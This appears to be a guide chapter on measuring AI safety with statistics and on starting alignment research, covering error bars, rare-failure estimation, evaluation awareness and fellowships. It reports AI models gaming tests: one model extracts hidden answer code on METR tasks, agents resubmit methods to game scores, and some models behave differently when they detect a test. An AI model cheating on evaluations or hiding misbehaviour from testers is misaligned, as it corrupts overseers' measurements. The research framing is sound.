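### Error bars and paired comparisons

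Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from all the questions someone could have asked. If a model gets a share $\bar s$ of $n$ independent questions right, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\bar s(1-\bar s)}{n}}$$

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score.

Suppose model A gets 80% of 1,000 questions right and model B gets 78%. Their standard errors are 1.26 and 1.31 points. If the two results were independent, the difference would have a standard error of $\sqrt{1.26^2 + 1.31^2}$, or 1.8 points, and a 2-point lead could easily be luck. But both models answered the same questions, and they tend to find the same ones hard. If their scores have a correlation of $\rho$, the right formula is

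$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

With $\rho = 0.7$ the standard error falls to 1.0 point, and the confidence interval runs from just above 0 to about 4 points. In this example the models differ on only 100 questions. A is right on 60 of them and B on 40. The other 900 don't help tell which model is better, so the result is about as surprising as 60 heads in 100 coin tosses.

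Error bars are too narrow if the questions come in related groups. A safety benchmark might contain 100 scenarios in ten wordings each, and a model that handles one wording well will probably handle the other nine. The clustered standard error first adds up the deviations within each group $c$:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c}(s_i - \bar s)\Big)^2}$$

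where $s_i$ is the score on question $i$. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. With errors that size, a supposed 95% interval contains the true value only about 57% to 76% of the time.

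Asking each question several times averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but not the luck of which questions are in the test. In one of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions can reliably detect a difference between two models as small as 13.2 points if each model answers every question once, and 7.5 points if each answers ten times. With unlimited answers, the limit would still be about 6.6 points. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour being tested.

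A researcher who compares six models makes 15 pairwise comparisons, and some may look significant by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the paired and clustered methods to any number of models. *evalci* (2026) introduces a Python library for this kind of analysis.

### What zero failures can rule out

The usual standard error is useless when a model never fails, because the formula gives zero. A better approach is to ask how high the failure rate $p$ could be if there were still a 5% chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials:

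$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model never fails in 3,000 trials, a developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, ten million uses would produce about 10,000 failures. To show with the same confidence that the expected number of failures in ten million uses is below one, the developer would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

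The bound also assumes that the trials are independent, that their prompts are the same kind as in real use, and that the judge catches every failure. If the judge misses half of the failures, the bound doubles to 0.2%. Suppose the 3,000 trials are 30 attempts at each of 100 scenarios, and the model either always passes or always fails a given scenario. Then there are effectively 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3%.

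Many safety tests sample one answer per prompt, so they can miss failures that appear in only some of a model's answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when the model was sampled 10,000 times on each. Errors by the judge that labeled the answers could account for some of this increase. A judge that wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers on average would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless.

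Drawing 10,000 answers per request is expensive, but other sciences have long estimated rare events without waiting for them to happen. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points to methods from statistical physics and computational chemistry. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They changed the model's activations to make harmful answers common, drew $k$ answers $x_i$ from this altered model, and corrected for the change:

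$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{altered}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. If 200 of 1,000 altered answers are harmful, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to write each of them, the original's rate is about 0.2/2,000, or one in 10,000. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the weights. It can also miss a kind of harmful answer that the altered model rarely writes.

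Angell and colleagues then had another model reword the requests without trying to make them more effective. One request about spreading xenophobic attitudes got a harmful answer from Phi-4 about once in a million attempts, but the most effective of 25 rewordings got one 19% of the time. A very precise estimate of the rate of harmful answers for one wording can therefore be nearly useless for estimating the rate for the topic.

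Someone without access to a model's weights can estimate the probability of a rare event by breaking it into several more common ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* for answers that were far too long or repetitive. The method keeps the prompts with the most extreme answers, searches nearby for more prompts whose answers are at least as extreme, and repeats. If it keeps 10% each time, three rounds reach events with a probability of one in 1,000. They needed as few as 200 evaluations. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution built from another model's token embeddings, so they warn against reading the results as failure rates in real use.

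### Forecasting the worst case from a small sample

Developers also want to know about prompts they haven't tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small test:

1. For each test prompt, estimate the probability $p$ that the model produces the bad behaviour.
2. Convert it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$.
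3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, $\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts that score above $\psi$.
4. Extend the line to $S = 1/n$ to forecast the highest score among $n$ prompts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples and which engineers use to estimate floods worse than any on record. It implies that $-\log p$ for the riskiest prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Here is an invented example with a factor of 1.5:

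| Number of prompts | Failure probability of the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 million | 1.7% |
| 10 million | 6.5% |

A developer who tested 1,000 prompts would almost certainly see no failures, but the forecast is that wide use will include a prompt that causes a failure about one time in 15.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They forecast the probability that the riskiest request would produce one specific harmful answer. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. The share was 86% when they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the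 scores.

They also tested misaligned choices, such as an assistant choosing to gain power or avoid being shut down. The inputs were system prompts for different jobs and personalities, and the model picked between two actions. When no test prompt had made the bad action the more likely choice, the average error in the forecast probability was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. The advantage is modest, and a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does when it can act.

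Later tests are less encouraging. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used real user prompts labeled toxic in a dataset and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

The forecast can be too low when real use contains a rare kind of prompt missing from the test. In one artificial experiment, specially optimized attacks made up 0.32% of prompts. A sample of 44 prompts has a 13% chance of including at least one such attack, compared with 94% for a sample of 891. If the small sample includes none, the line fitted to it describes only the ordinary prompts. The forecast can also be too low if the true curve bends away from a straight line.

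Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. This cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 in the artificial experiment, and a gentler version cut it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. But, as they acknowledge, training against an evaluation can make it a worse measure of safety, so researchers should check the result with measurements not used in training.

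Angell and colleagues got good forecasts by combining extreme value theory with importance sampling, but their test was much easier because the unseen set was only 2.3 times larger than the test set, and a random split could put rewordings of the same request in both. For now, such a forecast is better evidence that a model is dangerous than that it is safe.

### Item response theory and a disputed measurement

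A plain average treats every question alike. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question together. In a common version, model $m$ passes question $i$ with probability

$$p = \sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m - b_i)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_i$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With $a_i = 2$, a model half a point above the difficulty passes 73% of the time, and one half a point below passes 27% of the time.

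A question's information about ability is $a_i^2\,p(1-p)$, which is highest when the model passes half the time. A researcher can therefore get nearly the same precision from a shorter test by choosing questions near that difficulty. If $a_i$ is negative, better models fail the question more often, which may mean the answer key is wrong.

Item response theory transfers well to capability tests but less well to tests of safe behaviour. It needs results from many models, and its simplest form assumes that a single trait explains those results. A model might admit to failed software tests but lie under social pressure, and a single honesty score would hide the difference. Rare failures are also hard to measure this way, because a scenario that a model fails once in 1,000 attempts gives about 1/250 as much information as one with the same discrimination $a_i$ that it fails half the time.

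The time horizon that METR uses to track AI progress rests on a similar idea, with the time a task takes a person as its difficulty. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, and calculates the length of task that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the answer depended on how it scored cheating:

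| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Changing the scoring rule changed METR's estimate by a factor of at least 24, whereas the interval under the usual rule spans a factor of 8. More attempts at the same tasks would narrow each interval but would not help determine which rule is right.

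Counting cheating as failure measures how much the model achieves within the rules, but a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three resulting numbers robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals. A researcher with a similar problem should choose a main scoring rule before seeing the results and report the results under the other rules too.

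### Whether a benchmark measures what its name claims

A benchmark has construct validity if it measures the property it is meant to measure. Confidence intervals can't show this, since a test can measure the wrong thing precisely. One check is whether scores mostly follow general capability, as they do on many safety benchmarks. Another is whether scores predict behaviour outside the test, which matters more when deciding whether to release a model.

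OpenAI's Challenging Prompts evaluations did badly on the second check. They use real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and OpenAI reports the scores in its system cards. A better score should mean less misbehaviour in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores with rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT after several GPT-5-series releases. For kinds of banned content whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the evaluations predicted the direction of the change correctly only 54% of the time, little better than chance.

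The way OpenAI chose the prompts is a likely reason. Prompts on which earlier models misbehaved reflect those models' weaknesses, and the next model may have different ones. They are still useful for stress tests, but they are a poor guide to how often a new model will misbehave.

Williams and colleagues instead simulate deployment. They take recent conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. A grader then counts the misbehaviour. This method predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time on the same kinds of content. They fixed the GPT-5.4 predictions before looking at the real rates, so that evidence is stronger than the tests on earlier releases.

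The simulation did less well at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, its predictions were more accurate than the previous model's rates in only 11 of 20 categories. In the worst case, it predicted 1.7 instances of one kind of reward hacking per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as in how tools behaved, so better engineering may reduce them.

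### Models that recognize the test

Ordinary test-set statistics can't correct for evaluation awareness, because running more trials only gives a more precise estimate of how the model behaves when it detects signs of a test.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of conversations when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it recognizes 80% of test conversations and wrongly suspects a test in 5% of real ones, it will misbehave in 0.4% of test conversations and 1.9% of real ones. A larger test sample would narrow the confidence interval around 0.4% without correcting the underestimate.

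In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that the rate at which a model mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% during an OpenAI training run. Such remarks are easy to count, but a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Discarding the conversations that contain a remark doesn't solve this problem, because the model may have silently recognized the test in some of the remaining conversations, which probably also differ from the discarded ones in other ways.

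By 2026, evaluation awareness was disrupting safety assessments. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested that the results were unreliable.

Measurements of evaluation awareness are hard to compare across studies. The usual method shows a model a mixture of test transcripts and real ones and asks which are tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that 11.25% of the variance in such measurements came from which model had written the replies in the real transcripts. Changing that model could even reorder the ranking of the models being measured. Questions chosen because they worked well on one model performed near chance on others, so a low score may mean that the researcher asked the wrong question.

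Researchers have tried to correct for evaluation awareness by changing the model's activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites work by Hua and co-authors in which such changes reduced test-specific behaviour and made outputs more like those in deployment. The method is useful for checking whether a good result depends on the model recognizing the test. But the change may affect other behaviour too, so the experiment should compare it with random changes of the same size. For the same reason, the measured failure rate may not match the rate in real use.

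The other approach is to make the test harder to recognize. Williams and colleagues found that models suspected they were being tested about as often in simulated deployment as in real traffic, and much less often than in traditional evaluations. Outside researchers can start from public collections of conversations such as WildChat, which gave weaker but still informative predictions. Even this much data can miss rare failures. The team set its threshold for detecting new misbehaviour at about 0.003% of conversations, and a failure at that rate would still happen about 300 times in ten million uses.

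Testing a model in realistic conversations also can't rule out that it has learned to hide its misbehaviour everywhere. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. METR said that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

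## Choosing and running a first research project

Someone who can already train models and design experiments mostly needs to learn which experiments are worth running in alignment. A good default is to take these steps in order:

1. Start from an alignment problem.
2. Write down a claim about it that a developer would act on.
3. Find the simplest method that might already work.
4. Reproduce one published result.
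5. Change one thing.
6. Before the main experiment, write down the result that would end the project.

### From a problem to a claim

In January 2025, Anthropic published a list of open problems for researchers who wonder what work developers would find useful. It includes oversight that makes systematic errors and monitors that read a model's activations. It also includes detecting inputs that a strong model understands but a weaker one doesn't, a problem Anthropic's researchers believed nobody had studied. A 2026 list from Thinking Machines Lab concentrates on open-weight models. One of its questions is whether fine-tuning can improve a model's skill at defending computers more than its skill at attacking them.

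An entry on such a list has to be narrowed to a specific claim before it can be a project. For example, Anthropic warns that activation monitors trained on synthetic examples may fail on text the model produces itself. "Probes under distribution shift" is a topic within that problem, but a project could test the claim that probes trained on lies a model was instructed to tell miss most lies that a model learned to tell through reward. A developer who believed this claim would collect different training data. If neither the claim nor its opposite would change what anyone does, it's better to pick another claim.

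Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends a similar exercise in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The researcher names the real goal, then finds a "proxy task", an objective task that measures progress toward it. A commenter on the post objected that nobody can foresee the use of the most important breakthroughs, such as Newton's and Darwin's. That is a fair point about a research field, but a six-week first project is unlikely to produce one. The team also allows curiosity-driven work, provided the researcher limits the time spent on it and then checks the finding on a proxy task.

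Ethan Perez, who leads empirical alignment projects at Anthropic, sometimes starts from a problem and sometimes from a result that looks interesting, and works out how the result is useful later. In an interview about choosing projects, Perez said that relying only on interesting results probably suits junior researchers less well unless a mentor steers them. A commenter thought the approach was bad for anyone because it produces papers that somebody else would have written anyway. Perez replied that the two of them probably disagreed about whether alignment is short of ideas or of people to carry them out.

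Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tells beginners not to worry about the quality of the problem at first. In *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025), he suggests spending two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each before trying more ambitious work. He is writing partly for people who have never done research, so a machine learning researcher could do just one or two throwaway projects to learn the tools, then choose problems more carefully.

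### Baselines, reproduction and stopping

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind team's rule is to try prompting, probing or reading the chain of thought first, and to design a new method only when these fail. Perez gives a more detailed order in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*. He sends a model 10 to 100 messages by hand, then adds examples to the prompt, then samples several answers and keeps the best. Next he tries supervised fine-tuning, and he leaves reinforcement learning for last because it is slow and needs complicated code. Sampling many answers and reading the highest-scoring ones can also reveal a faulty reward before anyone trains on it.

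Nanda's *How I Think About My Research Process* recommends reproducing and extending a published paper, especially for people without a mentor. Reproduction gives researchers working code and a baseline result, and lets them discover any mismatch with the published result before they build on it. If they then change only one of the data, the model or the test, there are fewer explanations for any difference. Researchers can save time by using released models, such as Anthropic's AuditBench, a set of 56 language models with deliberately planted hidden behaviours.

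Perez and Nanda also differ on speed and on when to give up. When judging collaborators on experimental projects, Perez gives 70% of the weight to how quickly they get ideas to work. He keeps experiments he runs often under about 16 hours, so that one can run overnight, and uses 300 to 1,000 test examples. Nanda puts more emphasis on trying to disprove one's own findings. He works in sprints of one or two weeks and drops the project at the end of each sprint unless it looks very promising.

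Researchers who can run experiments quickly have more reason to decide beforehand what result would make them stop, because they can test many variants. If they try 20 useless variants, each with a 5% chance of looking significant, and the tests are independent, they have a 64% chance of at least one false success. Small test sets add uncertainty. With 300 independent examples, a measured failure rate of 5% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large effect but too large to compare rare failures.

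### Five small projects

The projects on weak labels and probes below address problems on Anthropic's list. The other three address questions from Thinking Machines Lab. The thresholds are judgements about how large an effect must be to matter, and a researcher should adjust them before seeing results.

| Question | Model | Data | Simplest baseline | Measure | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can 200 correct labels remove a bias towards long answers from a model trained on weak labels? | Qwen3-4B | Answer pairs with known winners, plus weak labels that often favour the longer answer | Training on the 200 correct labels alone | Accuracy where the shorter answer is right | Adding the weak labels gains less than 3 points |
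| Does a probe trained on instructed lies detect lies learned through reward? | Gemma-2-9B | Instructed lies for training, reward-learned lies for testing | Asking the model whether it lied | Share of lies caught at a 1% false positive rate | Three reinforcement learning runs fail to produce lying |
| Does a remedy for emergent misalignment still work when a question mentions the subject of the bad data? | Qwen2.5-7B | Bad medical advice with 5% ordinary conversations | The same question with an unrelated detail | Difference in misaligned answers | The whole confidence interval is below 5 points |
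| Does a data filter still catch hazardous text after paraphrasing? | A 61-million-parameter model trained from scratch | Medical text as a harmless stand-in, half of it paraphrased | A keyword list | Recall at a fixed loss of harmless text, then the trained model's loss on medical text | Better recall leaves the model's medical loss unchanged |
| Can a warning sign predict reward hacking 20 training steps ahead? | Qwen3-0.6B | Coding problems with a planted loophole | The current hacking rate | Prediction error on new training runs | It does no better than the baseline on ten new runs |

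### The emergent misalignment project in detail

Kaczér and colleagues found that mixing 5% ordinary conversations into harmful fine-tuning data prevented most of Qwen2.5-7B's misaligned answers to general questions. But when Dubiński and colleagues tried other mixtures on GPT-4o, it still gave misaligned answers to questions that resembled the harmful data. The project is to test whether Qwen2.5-7B also does this after training on the 5% mixture. If it does, a developer who uses the mixture would also need to test the model on questions that mention the subject of the fine-tuning data.

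The researcher writes 75 general questions in three versions each. For a question about what to do when bored, one version is neutral, another puts the person in a hospital waiting room, and the third puts them in an airport. The airport version is the baseline, because any added detail might change the answers.

There are three training sets: bad medical advice, bad medical advice mixed with 5% ordinary conversations, and good medical advice. The good advice is included to test whether any medical fine-tuning has the same effect. Five training runs on each set, plus the original model, give 16 models. Each model answers every version of every question ten times, for a total of 2,250 answers per model and 36,000 overall. A judge model scores each answer for alignment and coherence.

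The number of answers comes from a standard calculation. Suppose the remedied model gives misaligned answers to 2% of airport questions ($p_1$) and 7% of hospital questions ($p_2$). For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} \approx 266$$

independent answers. But ten answers to the same question tend to be alike. If their correlation is 0.2, the sample has to be $1 + 9 \times 0.2 = 2.8$ times larger, or about 744. Seventy-five questions with ten answers each give 750.

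Training runs differ, so collecting more answers from one trained model can't replace training several. If the effect varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, five runs give a 95% interval of about 3.7 points either side of the average. Three runs give about 7.5 points either side, which is too wide to be useful.

The computing cost is small. One run on 6,000 examples of about 300 tokens each takes roughly $8 \times 10^{16}$ operations, or a few minutes on a modern data-centre GPU. The whole project needs about 25 GPU-hours, which allows half an hour per run for loading and saving, several hours for generating answers, and as much again for mistakes. That comes to $75 at an assumed $3 an hour. Judging 36,000 answers of 600 tokens each, including instructions, adds perhaps $20 to $65 at $1 to $3 per million tokens.

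A more cautious estimate for the 15 training runs is about $315, assuming each run takes about 7 GPU-hours. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI agent working on a related question used about that much time per seed to repeat a fine-tuning result on Qwen models of 3 to 14 billion parameters.

| Week | Work | Continue only if |
|---|---|---|
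| 1 | Search papers, forums and company blogs for the same experiment. Write the questions and try them on the original model. | Nobody has already answered the question |
| 2 | Train one model on bad advice and one on the 5% mixture. Label 100 answers by hand, half of them ones the judge called misaligned. | Bad advice alone gives at least 10% misaligned answers, the mixture at least halves that, and the judge mostly agrees with the hand labels |
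| 3 | Save a dated copy of the questions and analysis plan. Train all 15 models from new seeds and generate answers overnight. | At least 80% of answers are coherent |
| 4 | Compute the hospital-airport difference for each run of the remedied model. Read every answer that the judge flagged. | The interval is above zero and reaches 5 points |
| 5 | Repeat the comparison with bad legal advice and a courthouse. | |
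| 6 | Write up the result and publish the code, questions and answers. | |

If the whole interval in week 4 lies below 5 points, the remedy has passed this test, and the researcher should skip to the write-up. Trying new settings until one brings out misalignment would be a different study and would need fresh questions to confirm its finding. If the interval includes both zero and 5 points, the researcher should report the result as inconclusive.

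### Mistakes newcomers make

The easiest mistake to carry over from machine learning is to assume that a better benchmark score means better underlying behaviour. The error becomes apparent when the gain disappears on a second benchmark for the same failure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) found that methods optimized on a single benchmark did not generalize. A researcher should therefore set aside at least one test and not look at it until the method is final.

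A missing baseline is easy to spot in a results table because the new method is compared only with an untreated model. Reviewers will ask whether a good prompt would have done as well. The FIBS probe for hidden goals, for example, would have looked much more impressive if the researchers hadn't compared it with simply asking the models.

A researcher who uses a toy setting needs to argue that its result should hold elsewhere. That argument needs to name the feature that makes the real problem hard and show where it appears in the toy version. In Jayabahu's simple deception game, for example, the probe may only have been reading a copy of the secret bit in the prompt. Results on hand-picked data may also fail to hold elsewhere, since the researcher may have chosen the cases where the method works.

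Newcomers also repeat existing work without knowing it. A lot of alignment research appears only on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or company blogs, so a search of conference papers misses it. Researchers often learn of the earlier work when their first reader sends them a link to it. Nanda calls this duplication a common mistake and recommends using a language model to search the literature. He also warns about fads, such as small improvements to sparse autoencoders, that outsiders take up just as researchers in the field are losing interest.

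Perez is less worried about overlap with other people's projects. In his tips, he says these projects are rarely as close as they look, and that a published result on the same question is something to build on. When another group is working on something similar, he suggests a half-hour call to compare plans. He generally considers reading papers less useful than running experiments, except on subjects with a lot of relevant earlier work, such as adversarial robustness and backdoors.

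### What automated researchers can do

AI agents now compete with newcomers on some of these projects. Anthropic's April 2026 study showed that agents could improve weak-to-strong training, as measured by a well-defined score. In August, Chen and colleagues had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten alignment failures in small open-weight models. The failures included deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong).

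For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score. Each failure had three to five benchmarks. If $s_b$ is the new result on benchmark $b$, $s_b^0$ the untrained model's result and 1 a perfect result, the score on $k$ benchmarks was

$$\left(\prod_{b=1}^{k}\frac{s_b - s_b^0}{1 - s_b^0}\right)^{1/k}$$

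The score is the geometric mean of the shares of the gap that a method closes on each benchmark. A method that closes 50%, 50% and 2% of the gaps has an ordinary average of 34% but a score of 17%, so agents couldn't do well by ignoring one benchmark. The evaluation also disqualified methods that significantly harmed general knowledge, mathematics or instruction following.

For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods also worked on larger models and in nearly all tests where another AI system tried to provoke the failure in conversation. So the agents did more than overfit their benchmarks, although every test was still a proxy for behaviour in real use.

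The comparison with people is less fair. Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each on an idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people had submitted ideas, which took them 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't see a result and try again, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy attempts. A fairer comparison is between two sets of 30 agent runs. The runs that started from a human idea did about as well as those in which the agents chose their own direction.

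In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which raised that model's score on an automated alignment audit to 65%. The released model scored 72%. Sonnet 5 had optimized against that audit, so the 65% may overstate how aligned the model was. Nobody tested whether the improvement would persist after further reinforcement learning.

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Agents cheated in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method and hoping to score higher by chance. Even so, agents would probably tune a fine-tuning recipe against public benchmarks faster than a newcomer who plans to spend three months on it.

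Agents did much worse when they had to decide what would count as an answer. Kirgis and colleagues took the main research questions from two unpublished conference papers, one about personas in language models and one about detecting distribution shift in models for tabular data. They gave each to a Claude Opus 4.8 agent with six days, $3,000 of API credit and access to GPUs. The original authors reviewed the resulting papers, scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

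The agents handled all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken GPU environments. But they abandoned their most ambitious ideas within about ten hours, after tests on small or artificial datasets, and wrote papers about negative results. AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments, and finished with more than half their API credit unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol made many of the same mistakes on the tabular question, though it used up its credit in just over two days.

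Two papers are very little evidence. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written them, and the reviewers had already answered the same questions their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, including Claude Opus 5, so these particular failures are a poor basis for planning a career. The expert reviews are public and make specific criticisms, such as poorly justified data and conclusions that go beyond the evidence. Other experts can check these criticisms in full only for the personas question, because the other original paper is still unpublished and the team has withheld the agent's paper and detailed logs for it.

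### Whether to choose problems without a clean score

One response is to leave well-measured problems to agents and work on the rest. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that important alignment tasks are hard to supervise, and that automated work on them could contain convincing errors that neither people nor agents notice. David Africa, who reviewed one of the rejected papers, thinks good judgement about research directions is more valuable when research is easy to execute. Africa wants the field to stop funding implementation capacity and instead fund people with that judgement and the infrastructure they need.

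The alternative is to build better scores so that agents can work on more of the field. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that the most promising work to automate is work that people can check by experiment or formal methods, and that a large amount of it could then help automate the rest. Chen and colleagues, whose agents have nothing to optimize without a test, suggest a tool that would turn a few transcripts of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test.

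Some researchers are trying to score research judgement. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, collects 92 pairs of safety research proposals and measures whether models prefer the same one as experienced researchers. Anthropic explains that the benchmark concentrates on cases where people agree, since otherwise there is no clear right answer. It therefore measures shared opinion and can't show whether an unpopular proposal would have turned out better.

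The case for better scores is stronger for a newcomer. Without a measure, a first project gets little feedback until an experienced researcher reads it, and Nanda considers research taste one of the slowest skills to learn. But a new score can be wrong, and agents will then optimize for the wrong thing very efficiently. There is no clean score for deciding whether a score measures the right thing, but a newcomer can work on a small piece of that problem by finding where a measure that developers already use fails.

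The emergent misalignment project does this for the standard general questions. An agent could probably do most of the training and sampling in weeks 2 and 3. The researcher's time would be better spent choosing settings that resemble how people will use the model, reading the answers the judge flagged, and checking a random sample of the rest.

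## Programmes, grants and jobs for researchers moving from machine learning

Researchers can enter alignment through a mentored fellowship, a grant that lets them stay in their current job, or a job application. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, advises machine learning researchers with several publications to apply only to the most selective fellowships or directly for full-time jobs.

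December is a poor month to start looking, because most winter rounds close in September or October. Nearly every programme keeps an interest form between rounds, and Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, recommends filling these in when nothing is open. The main full-time programmes stood as follows in December 2026:

| Programme | Length and place | Pay and compute | Applications |
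|---|---|---|---|
| MATS fellowship | 12 weeks, Berkeley or London | $6,400 a month plus housing and meals; up to $16,000 a month for compute | Winter round closed 6 September |
| MATS Residency | 6 to 24 months, London, Berkeley or Washington | $155,000 to $285,000 a year; no preset limit on compute | Closed 31 October, next window March 2027 |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months, Berkeley, London or remote | $3,850 a week; about $15,000 a month for compute | Rolling, but too late for the January cohort |
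| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | 5 months, Berkeley or remote | Monthly stipend; API credits | Closed 3 May, cohort under way |
| Astra Fellowship | 5 months, Berkeley | $8,400 a month; about $15,000 a month for compute | Cohort under way, interest form open |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks, London | £15,000 in total | Closed 20 September, next cohort June 2027 |
| ARENA | 4 to 5 weeks, London | Travel, accommodation and meals | Closed, interest form open |

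The Iliad Fellowship, which suits people who want to do mathematical work, takes applications until 16 December for a February start. MATS took applications for its summer 2026 cohort from 16 December to 18 January, so the summer 2027 round may open soon. However, MATS has since moved to three cohorts a year, so its dates could change.

### Professors and laboratory heads

Professors can already frame problems, supervise students and win grants, but they usually lack detailed knowledge of how developers train and test current models, and enough compute to work on models of a useful size. The easiest way to test fit is to give one student a six-week project before redirecting the whole group. If the result raises a question the professor would rather pursue than their existing work, it is worth applying for funding.

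The Alignment Project, UK AISI's research fund, has been one of the largest sources of grants for researchers who stay in their current jobs. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 60% of the shortlist. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and totalled £27 million, an average of about £450,000.

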